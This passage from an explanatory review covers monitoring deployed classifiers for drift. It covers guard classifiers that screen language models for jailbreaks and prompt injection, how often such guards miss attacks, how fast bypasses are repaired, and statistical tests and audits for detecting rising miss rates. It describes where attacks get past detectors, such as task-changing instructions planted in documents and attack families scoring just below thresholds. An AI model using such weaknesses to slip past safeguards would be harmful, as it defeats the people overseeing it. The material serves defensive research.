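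Enforcing the average more strictly can make short-term performance worse, as Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. Even at a constant miss rate of 1%, the number of misses in 10,000 positives has a standard deviation of about 10, so it will often be 90 or 110 instead of 100. A method that must keep the total much closer to 100 has to compensate for chance by allowing extra misses after a period with unusually few. Gui and colleagues prove that this effect appears once the permitted gap between the average and the target shrinks faster than 1/√*T*.

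*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives limits for shorter periods, but these become weaker as the drift grows.

All these updates also depend on prompt labels. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that when each label arrives τ cases late, the method behaves like τ separate, interleaved sequences, each with its own allowance for excess misses. In the example with a 1% target, the limit on the first year's misses is 15 of 1,200 positives if labels are prompt. If labels arrive a month (100 positives) late, there are 100 sequences with three extra misses each, and the limit rises to 312.

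## What has been found in the classifiers that guard language models?

AI companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but people can get past this training with jailbreaks. Some companies therefore add guard classifiers, which score users' messages, the model's replies, or both, and block anything that scores above a threshold. The positives here are dangerous exchanges. Some people deliberately look for misses, and companies get few labels because someone who gets past a guard classifier has no reason to report it.

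### Why an average miss rate is not enough

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system for guarding its Claude models. One classifier scored each request and another scored the reply as the model wrote it. The developers wrote rules about what to allow and generated training examples from them, so they could respond to a new threat by changing the rules. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of a rule that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

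In Anthropic's tests, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. A classifier could have that average because it misses a random 4.4% of attacks of every kind, or because it catches every kind except one, which makes up 4.4% of the test attacks and always succeeds. In the second case, an attacker who discovers that kind will use only that kind and get through every time.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A single answer that the classifiers failed to block would be of little use to such a person, but a universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in a subject, could supply all the answers. Universal jailbreaks are hard to find. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an early version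 of the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four got past it on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours of work.

### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that use a language model's internal computations to identify jailbreaks. They tested each detector on four fairly small models with twelve families of published attacks. They set the thresholds on 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%, then measured the rate on harmless prompts that real people had sent to chatbots. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these, depending on the model. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but not the rates observed for MTK.

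Real users' harmless prompts scored higher than the curated ones, so the original threshold was too low for them. A lower threshold does catch more attacks, and on Llama 2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of the attacks in each family at the original threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the threshold on real users' prompts, the false positive rate returned to about 5%, but the share of attacks caught fell to 57.0%. The original test had made it look possible to have both a 5% false positive rate and a 3.5% miss rate.

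The average of 57.0% also includes some almost complete failures. The table shows four of the worst combinations of attack family and model for MTK after the reset. The last column gives the calculated detection rate at a 5% false positive rate for a detector with the same AUROC, if its scores followed bell curves of equal width, as in the running example.

| Attack family and model | AUROC | Share caught | Share caught with bell curves |
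|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1, Llama 2 | 0.942 | 11.4% | 72% |
| Family 1, Llama 3 | 0.918 | 0.2% | 63% |
| Family 2, Llama 2 | 0.902 | 3.4% | 57% |
| Family 3, Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% | 65% |

As in the running example, a positive can outrank nearly all the negatives and still score below the threshold. On Llama 2, most of the first family's scores were bunched just below the threshold. Lowering it enough to raise the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would have raised the share caught from 11.4% to 100%. When scores are this close together, a small drift can make a detector that always caught a family miss it every time.

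When false positives were limited to a stricter 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families. MTK had its highest average AUROC, 0.962, on Llama 3, but caught only 17.4% of attacks there.

Fixing one weakness sometimes created others. MTK compares each prompt with a stored set of examples, and Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of these with examples resembling the first family. On Llama 3, the share of that family caught rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the share caught from 43.8% to 32.4% for the first family and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

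This study compares populations rather than dates, so it can't show how fast a deployed detector would get worse. Its attackers also didn't try to evade the detectors, so the miss rates are probably too low. But many misses would do no harm. When the researchers read 40 replies that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, only three met their stricter test of giving help that someone could act on.

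### Misses that look safe

Other guard classifiers check the emails, web pages and documents that an AI system reads while it works for prompt injection, which means instructions planted to divert the system from its task. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set the thresholds of three publicly released detectors so that each flagged 1% of harmless stand-alone prompts, then kept those thresholds for other kinds of text. The detectors missed 1% to 14% of jailbreak prompts. They did worst when an instruction inside a document changed the task without asking for anything obviously harmful, missing 69%, 69% and 97% of these cases.

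The detector gave the attacks it missed average probabilities of about 0.1% to 0.7% of being attacks, so a system that relied on the score would have treated them as almost certainly safe. Biswas measures this by averaging one minus that probability across all misses. The result was between 0.99 and 1 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. He calls the measure severity, but it describes the detector's confidence, not the harm from a miss.

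Part of this result follows from the thresholds, which were between 0.4% and 2.8%, so every miss had to have a probability below 2.8%. A very low probability for a missed attack also doesn't prove bad calibration. In the running example, the probabilities are exactly right at launch, yet every missed positive has a probability below about 0.2% because positives are so rare.

In Biswas's test sets, however, attacks were common enough that such low probabilities were badly wrong. Overall calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, can miss this problem when the base rate is low, for much the same reason that accuracy can mislead. On a test of harmful instructions planted in documents, one detector had an overall calibration error of 0.062 but an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 documents contained an attack, so a detector that gave every document a probability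 of zero would have had an overall error of just 0.072.

Biswas ran the planted instructions on two language models. About 41% worked on one and 43% on the other, and the detectors had missed between 53% and 98% of those that worked.

With thresholds reset on harmless documents of the same kind to allow a 1% false positive rate, the detectors still missed 68% to 100% of the planted instructions, because they were poor at ranking documents with planted instructions above harmless ones. Biswas also prompted a general language model to act as a judge. This fourth detector ranked the task-changing instructions fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.909, but missed 80.5% of them at the old threshold. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so a lower threshold would probably have caught more attacks while keeping the false positive rate within 1%.

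These results again compare kinds of text rather than performance over time, but Biswas cites earlier research in which the miss rates of deployed filters rose over months as attacks evolved.

### A perfect result in calibration

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a guardrail for AI agents that pass messages to one another. The guardrail flags a reply whose wording is close to the documents the agent has read, since the agent may have copied a planted instruction. For each of two models, Xiao set the threshold on 192 legitimate replies, aiming to flag almost none, and the guardrail flagged none. Xiao then tested it on another 192 legitimate replies from each model, this time to requests with new templates and source formats. It flagged 15 (7.8%) of those from GPT-6 Luna and 69 (35.9%) from GPT-6.1 Sol.

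The higher threshold also made the guardrail miss nearly all the attacks that worked. In 19 of Xiao's 72 tests with Luna, a planted instruction passed through the first agent's reply and changed what two later agents did. The guardrail caught 11 of these at its default threshold but only one at the higher threshold. Sol passed on no planted instructions that worked, so the guardrail had nothing to catch.

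The result of 0 flags out of 192 is weaker evidence than it would be from 192 independent replies, because the replies came from only 24 request templates and replies to the same template are likely to get similar scores. If either all or none of the replies to each template were flagged, zero flags from 24 templates would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of almost 12%. Luna's 7.8% could therefore be due to chance in the choice of templates, but Sol's 35.9% is too high for that explanation.

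The rates also depend on what people ask the agents to do. Half of Xiao's legitimate requests asked for a quotation or the reuse of a template, and at the default threshold the guardrail flagged every reply that did this correctly. Sol followed such requests more faithfully than Luna, which is probably why it had more false positives. A company that switched to a more capable model could also see more false positives, even if its users' requests stayed the same.

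### When the model underneath changes

Some guard classifiers take as input an embedding, a list of numbers that the language model computes to represent the text, rather than the text itself. If the developers update the model, the same text may get different numbers. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by training a classifier to recognise toxic comments from embeddings and then adding noise to the embeddings. Noise above 0.02 on the paper's scale reduced the AUROC from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.5, no better than chance. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its wrong decisions had confidence above 0.80.

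They describe this noise as about 2% of the embedding's length, equivalent to turning it by about 1°. Both figures are much too low for random noise. Each embedding has a length of 1 and at least 896 numbers. With 896 numbers, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each one gives a total noise of length 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6. That is 60% of the embedding's length, enough to turn it by about 31°.

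Sahoo and colleagues also report a similar collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This result is hard to explain because their classifier was linear, so the added vector should move all its scores by nearly the same amount and leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, almost unchanged.

They acknowledge that their noise may not resemble a real update, and they didn't test one. The study shows that a classifier can stay confident after its inputs have become largely noise, but not that ordinary updates cause this. Their advice to retrain the classifier whenever the model changes is still sensible, because nothing guarantees that the classifier's inputs will keep their meaning. The drop in average confidence would be easy to detect by comparing the average over a few thousand cases with the figure at launch.

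### Correcting a classifier without retraining it

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, propose a way to correct a guard classifier's decisions without changing the classifier. They fit two small linear models, one for exchanges the classifier passed and one for those it blocked. Each model uses the classifier's internal computations to estimate the chance that the decision is wrong. If the estimate is above 50%, the system reverses the decision.

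They tried this with three classifiers on two datasets. It caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe exchanges that the classifiers had missed. The share of safe exchanges that the system blocked fell by up to 5.3 percentage points in some combinations of classifier and dataset and rose by up to 7.0 in others. A language model supplied the labels for fitting and testing. Agreement with human labels improved in four of the six combinations.

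Sandoval and Topcu also simulated 100 episodes of drift by gradually mixing in a category of harm that was absent from the data used to fit the small models. When a monitor raised an alarm, they labelled new cases and refitted the small models. In 79 episodes, the refitted system passed their test with at most 1,500 labels, typically 600. With as many labels as the data could supply, it passed in 87. In one of the remaining episodes, they retrained the classifier itself and then refitted the small models, after which the system passed the test.

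The test was fairly easy to pass, since the share of unsafe exchanges caught could be up to 5 percentage points lower than before the drift. In the running example, that tolerance would let the miss rate nearly triple, from 2.8% to 7.8%. Only 44 of the 79 successful refits increased the share of unsafe exchanges caught, and the median change was 1.4 points. The test used 300 labels, which gave a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so some refits may have passed by luck. Others may have passed because the drift had done little damage.

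The drift experiments used only one classifier, and the attacks arrived on a fixed schedule. The method also needs access to the classifier's internal computations, which a company that rents its classifier may not have. A version that used only the classifier's score caught fewer of the missed exchanges in every comparison. In five longer runs, the researchers introduced one new category after another and updated what the monitor treated as normal traffic after each repair. Two of these runs ended when a new category raised no alarm. By then, the traffic treated as normal included earlier attacks.

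### What Anthropic reports from production

Academic tests usually allow far more false positives than a company can accept. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.38% for Anthropic's first classifiers on production traffic and 0.05% for a later system. In a million harmless requests, these rates would mean about 3,800 and 500 refusals, compared with 10,000 at the 1% false-positive rate allowed in the study of jailbreak detectors.

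The later system uses a small linear classifier to read Claude's internal computations in every exchange. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which checks both the request and the reply. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, without letting it block anything. They also paid people to attack this system and three others, and counted the high-risk vulnerabilities the attackers found, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

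| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Latest system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The previous generation in this table had the older design, but its refusal rate was already 0.073%, so most of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% didn't require the new design. Cunningham and colleagues had set the previous generation's threshold to refuse 0.1% of prompts in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Production refusals were below this target, whereas MTK's false positives were several times higher than planned. This is probably because WildChat resembles real traffic more closely than curated instructions do. Tehabsim and colleagues also found that thresholds carried over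 better from one group of real users to another.

The evidence on misses is weaker. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the latest system. If it were as vulnerable as the previous generation, that many attempts would reveal 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement may well be real, but one discovery is too few to be sure. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the latest system in these tests. With substantial effort and automated tools, experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence.

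A low refusal rate can't fill this gap, and one month of traffic can't show whether performance changed over time. All these figures come from the company that built the system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the risk of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. He proposes legislation that would include testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in AI companies.

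### The time between a bypass and its repair

If a company repairs each bypass after people discover it, the risk depends on how often new ones appear and how long each one works. When they don't overlap,

share of days exposed = bypasses a year × average days each one works / 365.

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expects highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or 37 to 73 days a year. It also says that adjusting the classifiers to fix a weakness can often take 1 to 10 days. If every fix took 10 days, about four to seven public jailbreaks a year would be enough to reach that limit. A weakness that needs a new kind of defence could take weeks or months to fix, and one that took 60 days would by itself exceed the 37-day limit.

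The share of days also doesn't show how the exposure is spread over the year. Forty bypasses that each work for one day and a single bypass that works for 40 days both expose the model for 11% of the year. The single long bypass would be much more useful to someone who needs weeks of continuous help. Even the short ones would be dangerous if an attacker could get a useful plan in one sitting, and the report notes some uncertainty about this.

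The estimate covers only jailbreaks that anyone can find with an internet search. An attacker may discover one privately and use it before Anthropic knows it exists. Anthropic considers this unlikely because many other people are looking for the same weaknesses and the company pays up to $26,000 to those who report one. However, a private jailbreak that nobody reports would barely show up in the company's figures.

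Anthropic tested how well its repairs work on later attacks. It split about 16,000 prompts from people testing its defences into an earlier and a later half, then trained a classifier on variations it generated from the earlier attacks. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one to two hours, though deployment could add days. The repair also raised false positives on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Both halves came from the same testing effort, so the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones more than a new kind of attack would. Anthropic expects that some future attacks will get around such repairs entirely.

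The company commits to reviewing its whole argument for the safeguards at least once a year and before it releases a model with significantly different capabilities. If it learns of a change that could seriously weaken the argument, it commits to investigating and taking corrective action within 30 days. A universal jailbreak that stayed public for those 30 days would use up most of a 37-day allowance.

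## How soon can monitoring show that the risk has grown?

How soon monitoring can show that the risk has grown depends mainly on whether the team has true labels for recent positives. With these labels, the team can see directly which positives the classifier missed, but it has to pay for them or wait for them. The classifier's scores are free and available immediately, but they can change without any harm, and a harmful change may leave nearly all of them the same.

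### Monitoring without labels

A common approach is to compare recent scores with reference scores from around launch. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic reduces the comparison to one number. For each value *x*, the team takes the share *F* of recent scores at or below *x* and the same share of reference scores. The statistic is the largest difference between the two:

*D* = max |*F*(recent, *x*) − *F*(reference, *x*)|.

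If 70% of the reference scores are at or below 0.1 but only 45% of the recent ones are, the difference at 0.1 is 0.25, so *D* is at least 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when *D* exceeds a limit that it would rarely exceed by chance. With a large reference set and *n* independent recent scores, a limit of about 1.36/√*n* gives a 5% chance of a false alarm at each comparison.

In the running example, with a million cases a month, the limit for *D* is 0.00136. When the positives' mean score falls from 5 to 4, *D* for the positives alone is 0.38. But only one case in 10,000 is positive, so *D* for all cases is about 0.00004. The team would need more than a billion cases, or about a century of data, to detect the change this way. A rise of 0.01 in the negatives' mean score gives a *D* of 0.004, which is enough for an alarm in the first month, although the rise adds only about 34 false positives.

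The same scores are more useful if the team counts only the highest ones. At launch, about 50 cases a month score above 5, and nearly all of them are positive. After the drift, only about 16 score that high, a drop much too large to be chance. However, a fall in the base rate could produce the same drop while making severe harms rarer, so the team would still need labels to find out which had happened. The count also wouldn't reveal a new kind of positive that scored like an ordinary negative.

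*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that statistical tests on single inputs detect changes correctly but can be too sensitive, because they don't consider the model's performance. Some newer methods are designed to flag only harmful changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes one called D3M, which uses disagreement between predictions. Its statistical guarantees hold only under assumptions about the drift, and its detection rate varied from run to run.

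### A test on guard classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a KS monitor on four guard classifiers. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or real jailbreaks. The 800 runs covered every combination of the four classifiers, five kinds of change, 20 random seeds and two window sizes (the latest 100 or 200 scores). A run succeeded if the first alarm came after the change and the monitor stayed silent on a separate stream with no change.

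The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of runs. With the smaller window, the mean delay was 39.7 cases. Every run eventually produced an alarm, so all the failures were false alarms rather than undetected changes. The delay varied a lot; for example, the monitor detected paraphrased requests after 28 cases with one classifier and after 86 with another.

Leong warns that these figures measure how well the monitor detects changed scores, not lost accuracy. The prompts before the change were harmless and most of those after it were harmful, so a classifier that correctly gave the harmful ones high scores would set off the alarm. In a smaller test, Leong used 22 harmful prompts that an automated attack had altered until one classifier scored them as safe. The monitor on that classifier failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs, even though four of the prompts were cut short and lost the altered part. The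 monitor is least able to detect a change when the classifier is failing in this way, because a successful attack produces scores like those of harmless traffic.

A complete switch from one kind of prompt to another is also easier to detect than a few harmful prompts among many ordinary ones. In one simulation, the KS monitor had an 80% chance of detecting a change only when at least 20% of cases had changed. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, had the same chance when 4% had changed, after about 930 cases. Positives in the running example are a much smaller share, at 0.01% of cases.

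False alarms would be a serious problem at that scale. The monitor raised a false alarm on 2% to 9.5% of streams of 500 harmless prompts, depending on the classifier. A service with a million cases a month handles 2,000 such streams, so the same rates would mean 40 to 190 false alarms a month. When Leong tested one classifier on a more varied mixture of harmless chat, code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm limit on representative traffic reduced it to 2.6%.

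Leong also used the alarm to start a repair by importance weighting, which gives old labelled cases more weight if they resemble the new traffic. Leong estimated the weights by training a second model to tell the embeddings of old prompts from those of new ones. For three of the four guard classifiers, this model separated the two sets perfectly, so every old case got the lowest weight allowed. Because the weights were all equal, the reweighting had no effect, and nothing in the system's output showed the failure. Compressing each embedding to 32 numbers restored most of the lost reliability for two classifiers on real jailbreaks, but Leong didn't test this remedy on the other kinds of change.

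### Checking labels continuously

A team that has true labels can track the miss rate directly. Suppose it tests every month whether the rate has risen, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard test with a 10% false alarm rate and recalculated it as data arrived. The chance of a false alarm soon exceeded 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the checks keeps the overall chance within 10% but makes each check less likely to detect a real change.

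Sequential tests let the team check as often as it likes. One type works like a series of bets against the claim that the miss rate is acceptable. The team picks a tolerated miss rate *r* and starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. After each labelled positive, it multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(*e* − *r*),

where *e* is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and λ is a stake that the team sets before it learns the outcome. If the true miss rate never exceeds *r*, no choice of stakes makes the wealth grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, a result called Ville's inequality. An alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however often the team checks.

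Suppose the team tolerates a miss rate of 5% and uses a stake of 3. Each miss then multiplies the wealth by 3.85, and each catch multiplies it by 0.85. At the launch miss rate of 2.8%, the wealth shrinks towards zero. If the miss rate is 18.1% from the start of the test, the wealth reaches 20 after an average of about 30 labelled positives. If every positive were labelled promptly, this would take about nine days.

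Podkopaev and Ramdas use a related test on the running risk, which is the average expected loss over all cases since launch. They calculate an upper confidence limit for the loss before launch and a lower one for the running risk, which stays valid under continuous checking. The alarm sounds when

lower limit on the running risk > upper limit on the original risk + tolerance.

The tolerance lets the team ignore drift that does little damage. The test doesn't assume a particular kind of drift, such as covariate shift or label shift, but it requires each loss to have a known maximum.

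In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred, shifted or drew a zigzag line over images of handwritten digits, then tested whether a classifier's error rate had risen by 10%. Only the shifted images consistently set off the alarm, although they look the least damaged to a person. In another experiment, they added three strengths of fog to photographs and tested a model that lists possible labels for each photograph. Only the thickest fog consistently made the lists omit the right label often enough to set off an alarm. A monitor that compared only the images could have raised alarms for the harmless changes too.

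### Adding labels from another model

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend the running-risk test to cases without true labels. Another model labels those cases, and a small set of true labels corrects its mistakes. In the simplest version,

estimated loss = average loss by model-made labels on the unlabelled cases + (average true loss − average loss by model-made labels) on the labelled cases.

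Suppose the classifier's error rate, measured against model-made labels, is 10% on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 cases with true labels, the model-made labels give an error rate of 11%, but the true rate is 14%. Adding this 3-point difference to the 10% gives a corrected estimate of 13%. Even if the labelling model is poor, the estimate is right on average and the test keeps its limit on false alarms, but the estimate is noisier, which can delay detection.

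Zhang and colleagues tested how soon an alarm would come with one true label and 15 model-made labels at each time step. As they added noise to photographs, a classifier's average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 800 when they used only the true labels. In a second experiment, a language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with both kinds of label and about step 530 with only the true labels.

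The model-made labels shortened the delay by 20% in the first experiment and 12% in the second. A better labelling model shortened it more. On the question-answering task, the alarm came at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1, compared with step 509 with a small open model. By default, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a team that wanted fewer false alarms would have to wait longer.

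Neither experiment involved rare positives. In the running example, only one case in 10,000 is positive, so the team would have to label hundreds of thousands of randomly chosen cases before the correction was based on more than a few positives.

### Why a running average reacts slowly

Both versions of the running-risk test average over the whole time since launch, so a long period of good performance can hide a recent decline. Suppose the miss rate was 2.8% for *T* months and then jumped to 18.1%. Even if the team knew every label at once, the running average would pass 5% only after

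*T* × (5 − 2.8) / (18.1 − 5) ≈ 0.17*T* months.

| Good months before the drift | Further months until the average passes 5% |
|---|---|
| 12 | 2.0 |
| 36 | 6.0 |
| 60 | 10.1 |

Alarms would be slowest for the most trusted classifiers, those with the longest good records. The betting test with a fixed stake has a similar weakness, because after a good year its wealth is so close to zero that reaching 20 would take more than 13 months at the higher miss rate.

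In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) test the current risk instead of the running average. They adapt the stake to recent results, but their limit on the delay still grows with the length of the good period. Using only the most recent data makes the test react faster but raises the chance of a false alarm. They tried several methods on five years of satellite images, using a classifier trained on the previous 11 years. Betting gave the shortest delay among the methods with a limit on false alarms. Comparing the observed average error with the tolerated level was faster but raised some alarms too early.

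Another remedy is to start a new test at every labelled positive and raise an alarm when any test reaches its limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a classic result that if each test has a chance δ of ever raising a false alarm, the average time until the first false alarm is at least 1/δ observations. To average ten years, or 12,000 positives, between false alarms, the team in the running example would raise the wealth limit from 20 to 12,000. It would then need about 90 labelled positives to detect the jump to 18.1%, no matter how long the classifier had worked well.

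Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, calculate two ranges of plausible values for the average loss, one working forwards from launch and the other backwards from the present. The monitor raises an alarm when the two ranges no longer overlap. In one simulated trial, the mean of a bell curve with standard deviation 1 rose from 0 to 0.4 after 800 observations, and the alarm came 464 observations later. The delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the change, so a rise half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

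These faster tests limit only how often false alarms happen on average, whereas the original tests limit the chance that one ever happens. The weaker guarantee is probably the better choice for a classifier that might cause severe harm, because a false alarm every few years is much less damaging than months of extra misses.

### Testing the severe losses themselves

Monitoring the miss rate doesn't show whether each miss has become more harmful. Banks face a similar problem when they check whether their forecasts of large trading losses are high enough. Under newer banking guidelines, banks measure this risk by CVaR, also called expected shortfall, and must compare their forecasts with actual losses.

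Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, examine a recent way to do this by betting. It uses an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the claim under test is true. For a loss *L* and a tail fraction τ, the e-value is

max(*L* − VaR, 0) / [τ × (CVaR − VaR)],

where VaR and CVaR are the stated figures. If the stated CVaR is too low, the e-value averages more than 1, and bets on it tend to gain. Unlike the running-risk test, this one needs no maximum loss.

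At launch, the running example has a VaR of zero and a CVaR of 0.56 severe harms for the worst 5% of months. A month's e-value is therefore its number of severe harms divided by 0.028, which is 0 in most months and about 36 in a month with one severe harm. If the team stakes a tenth of its wealth each month, a month without a severe harm multiplies the wealth by 0.9 and a month with one multiplies it by about 4.5. Three months with one severe harm each, within a total of 17 months, would be enough to trigger an alarm set at a wealth of 20.

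After the drift, the test has only slightly better than an even chance of raising an alarm within those 17 months, and people would already have suffered the harms that triggered the alarm. Testing the miss rate is much faster if labels are available, so testing the losses is mainly useful for detecting larger losses per miss.

The bank's stated VaR may also be wrong, which could cause a false alarm. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) doesn't use a stated VaR. Instead, it calculates the wealth under many possible VaR values and uses the smallest result, so the false alarm guarantee still holds if one of those values is correct. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes tests of this kind for other risk measures that don't require all the losses to come from the same distribution.

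### How many labels an audit needs

When positives are rare, the main difficulty is finding enough of them to label. In the running example, 50 labelled positives would be enough for a useful check. If the team raised an alarm at five or more misses among the 50, it would have a 1.3% chance of a false alarm if the miss rate were unchanged since launch, and a 96% chance of detecting a rise to 18.1%. But finding 50 positives would require labelling about 500,000 randomly chosen cases. At $10 per label, this would cost $5 million, about 24 times the average monthly loss after the drift.

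Labelling only the flagged cases takes much less work, but it can't reveal the cases the classifier missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example in which a language model marked job postings as remote. Checking only the marked postings would have shown that about 95% of them were remote according to their text, but not that the model had missed 50% of the remote postings in the lowest-paid fifth and 59% in the highest-paid fifth.

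*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels from flagged cases, however many, cannot set a meaningful limit on the number of misses. The team has to sample cases that the classifier passed. If a share *q* of those are misses, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes none is about e^(−*qn*), which is 5% when *qn* is 3. Finding no misses in the sample therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the share is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, the team needs about 300,000 labels with no misses.

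Even before its performance declines, the classifier would often fail this audit. At launch, about one passed case in 360,000 is a miss, so a sample of 300,000 has only a 43% chance of containing none. If it contains one, the team needs about 474,000 labels in total to show that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. That rate still allows about ten misses a month, or a miss rate of nearly 10%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly warn that if 1% of items are relevant and an audit shows that missed relevant items make up at most 0.5% of all items, the filter may still be missing half of the relevant items.

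They also prove that a better-designed audit can't avoid most of this labeling. To rule out *m* misses among *N*₀ passed cases, any audit whose guarantee holds wherever the misses are must label a number of passed cases roughly proportional to *N*₀/*m*, even if it chooses each case based on earlier results. The team must also fix the audit's rules before anyone sees the labels. If it keeps adjusting the threshold until the audit sample looks clean, it loses the guarantee.

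### Planted positives

A team can avoid searching for rare positives by sending known positives through the live system and counting how many get no flag. With 100 such cases a month, it would expect about 3 misses at launch and 18 after the drift. An alarm set at eight or more misses in a month would go off falsely about once in 12 years, and it would detect the rise in the miss rate to 18.1% in the first month more than 99% of the time.

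Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the miss rate only doubled, from 2.8% to 5.6%, monitoring would have about a one in five chance of raising an alarm each month. Combining several months of data in a sequential test would help.

Planted cases are also good for detecting silent faults. If the team plants about three a day and a broken data feed gives every case a low score, all three will go unflagged on the first day. If the miss rate were still what it was at launch, the chance of missing all three would be about 1 in 45,000. However, the planted cases have to go through the same data feeds as real ones, or they won't reveal a fault there.

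The main weakness of planted positives is that they represent only the kinds the team already knows. Suppose 15 of the 100 real positives each month are of a new kind that always scores below the threshold. The classifier then misses about 17% of real positives but still only 2.8% of the planted ones. Miss rates can differ greatly between kinds of positive, as with the jailbreak detector that missed nearly every attack from one family. Adding newly discovered attacks to the planted set helps, but the set still can't include undiscovered ones.

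### Choosing which cases to label

Random labeling spends most of the effort on cases that are obviously negative. In the running example, about 95% of misses at launch and 87% of misses after the drift score between 2 and the threshold of 3.09. Only about 21,800 negatives a month score in that range. The team could label half of the cases there and one in 1,000 of those that score below 2, about 11,900 labels in total. It would find 1.3 misses in an average month at launch and about 8 after the drift. This would distinguish performance after the drift from performance at launch nearly as well as 500,000 random labels, with about 2% as many labels.

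The team then has to weight each selected case by 1 divided by its chance of selection. A miss that scores between 2 and 3.09 counts as 2, and a miss that scores below 2 counts as 1,000. Without these weights, the team would greatly overestimate how common misses are. The weighted estimate is right on average, but it can vary widely. After the drift, about two misses a month score below 2, and the sample will nearly always contain neither. Once in a few decades it will contain one, and the estimate for that month will jump by 1,000.

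*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) reduces this variation by combining two methods. It divides the cases into groups, gives each group its fair share of the labels, and favours likely errors when choosing which cases to label within each group. With 100 labels on handwritten digits, the mean squared error of the estimate was about one-ninth of that from random sampling, so the combined method could have matched random sampling's precision with roughly a ninth of the labels. With 500 labels on loan defaults, it was only 1.42 times as efficient as random sampling.

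Targeted sampling can be worse than random sampling if it relies on poor guesses about where the errors are. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling likely errors more often was 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling, but 1.65 times as efficient when the cases were also divided into groups. On another set of digits, adding groups reduced the efficiency from 3.44 to 2.20 times that of random sampling. The classifiers in these tests made errors on 0.4% to 19% of cases, so misses as rare as one in 50,000 would be much harder to measure.

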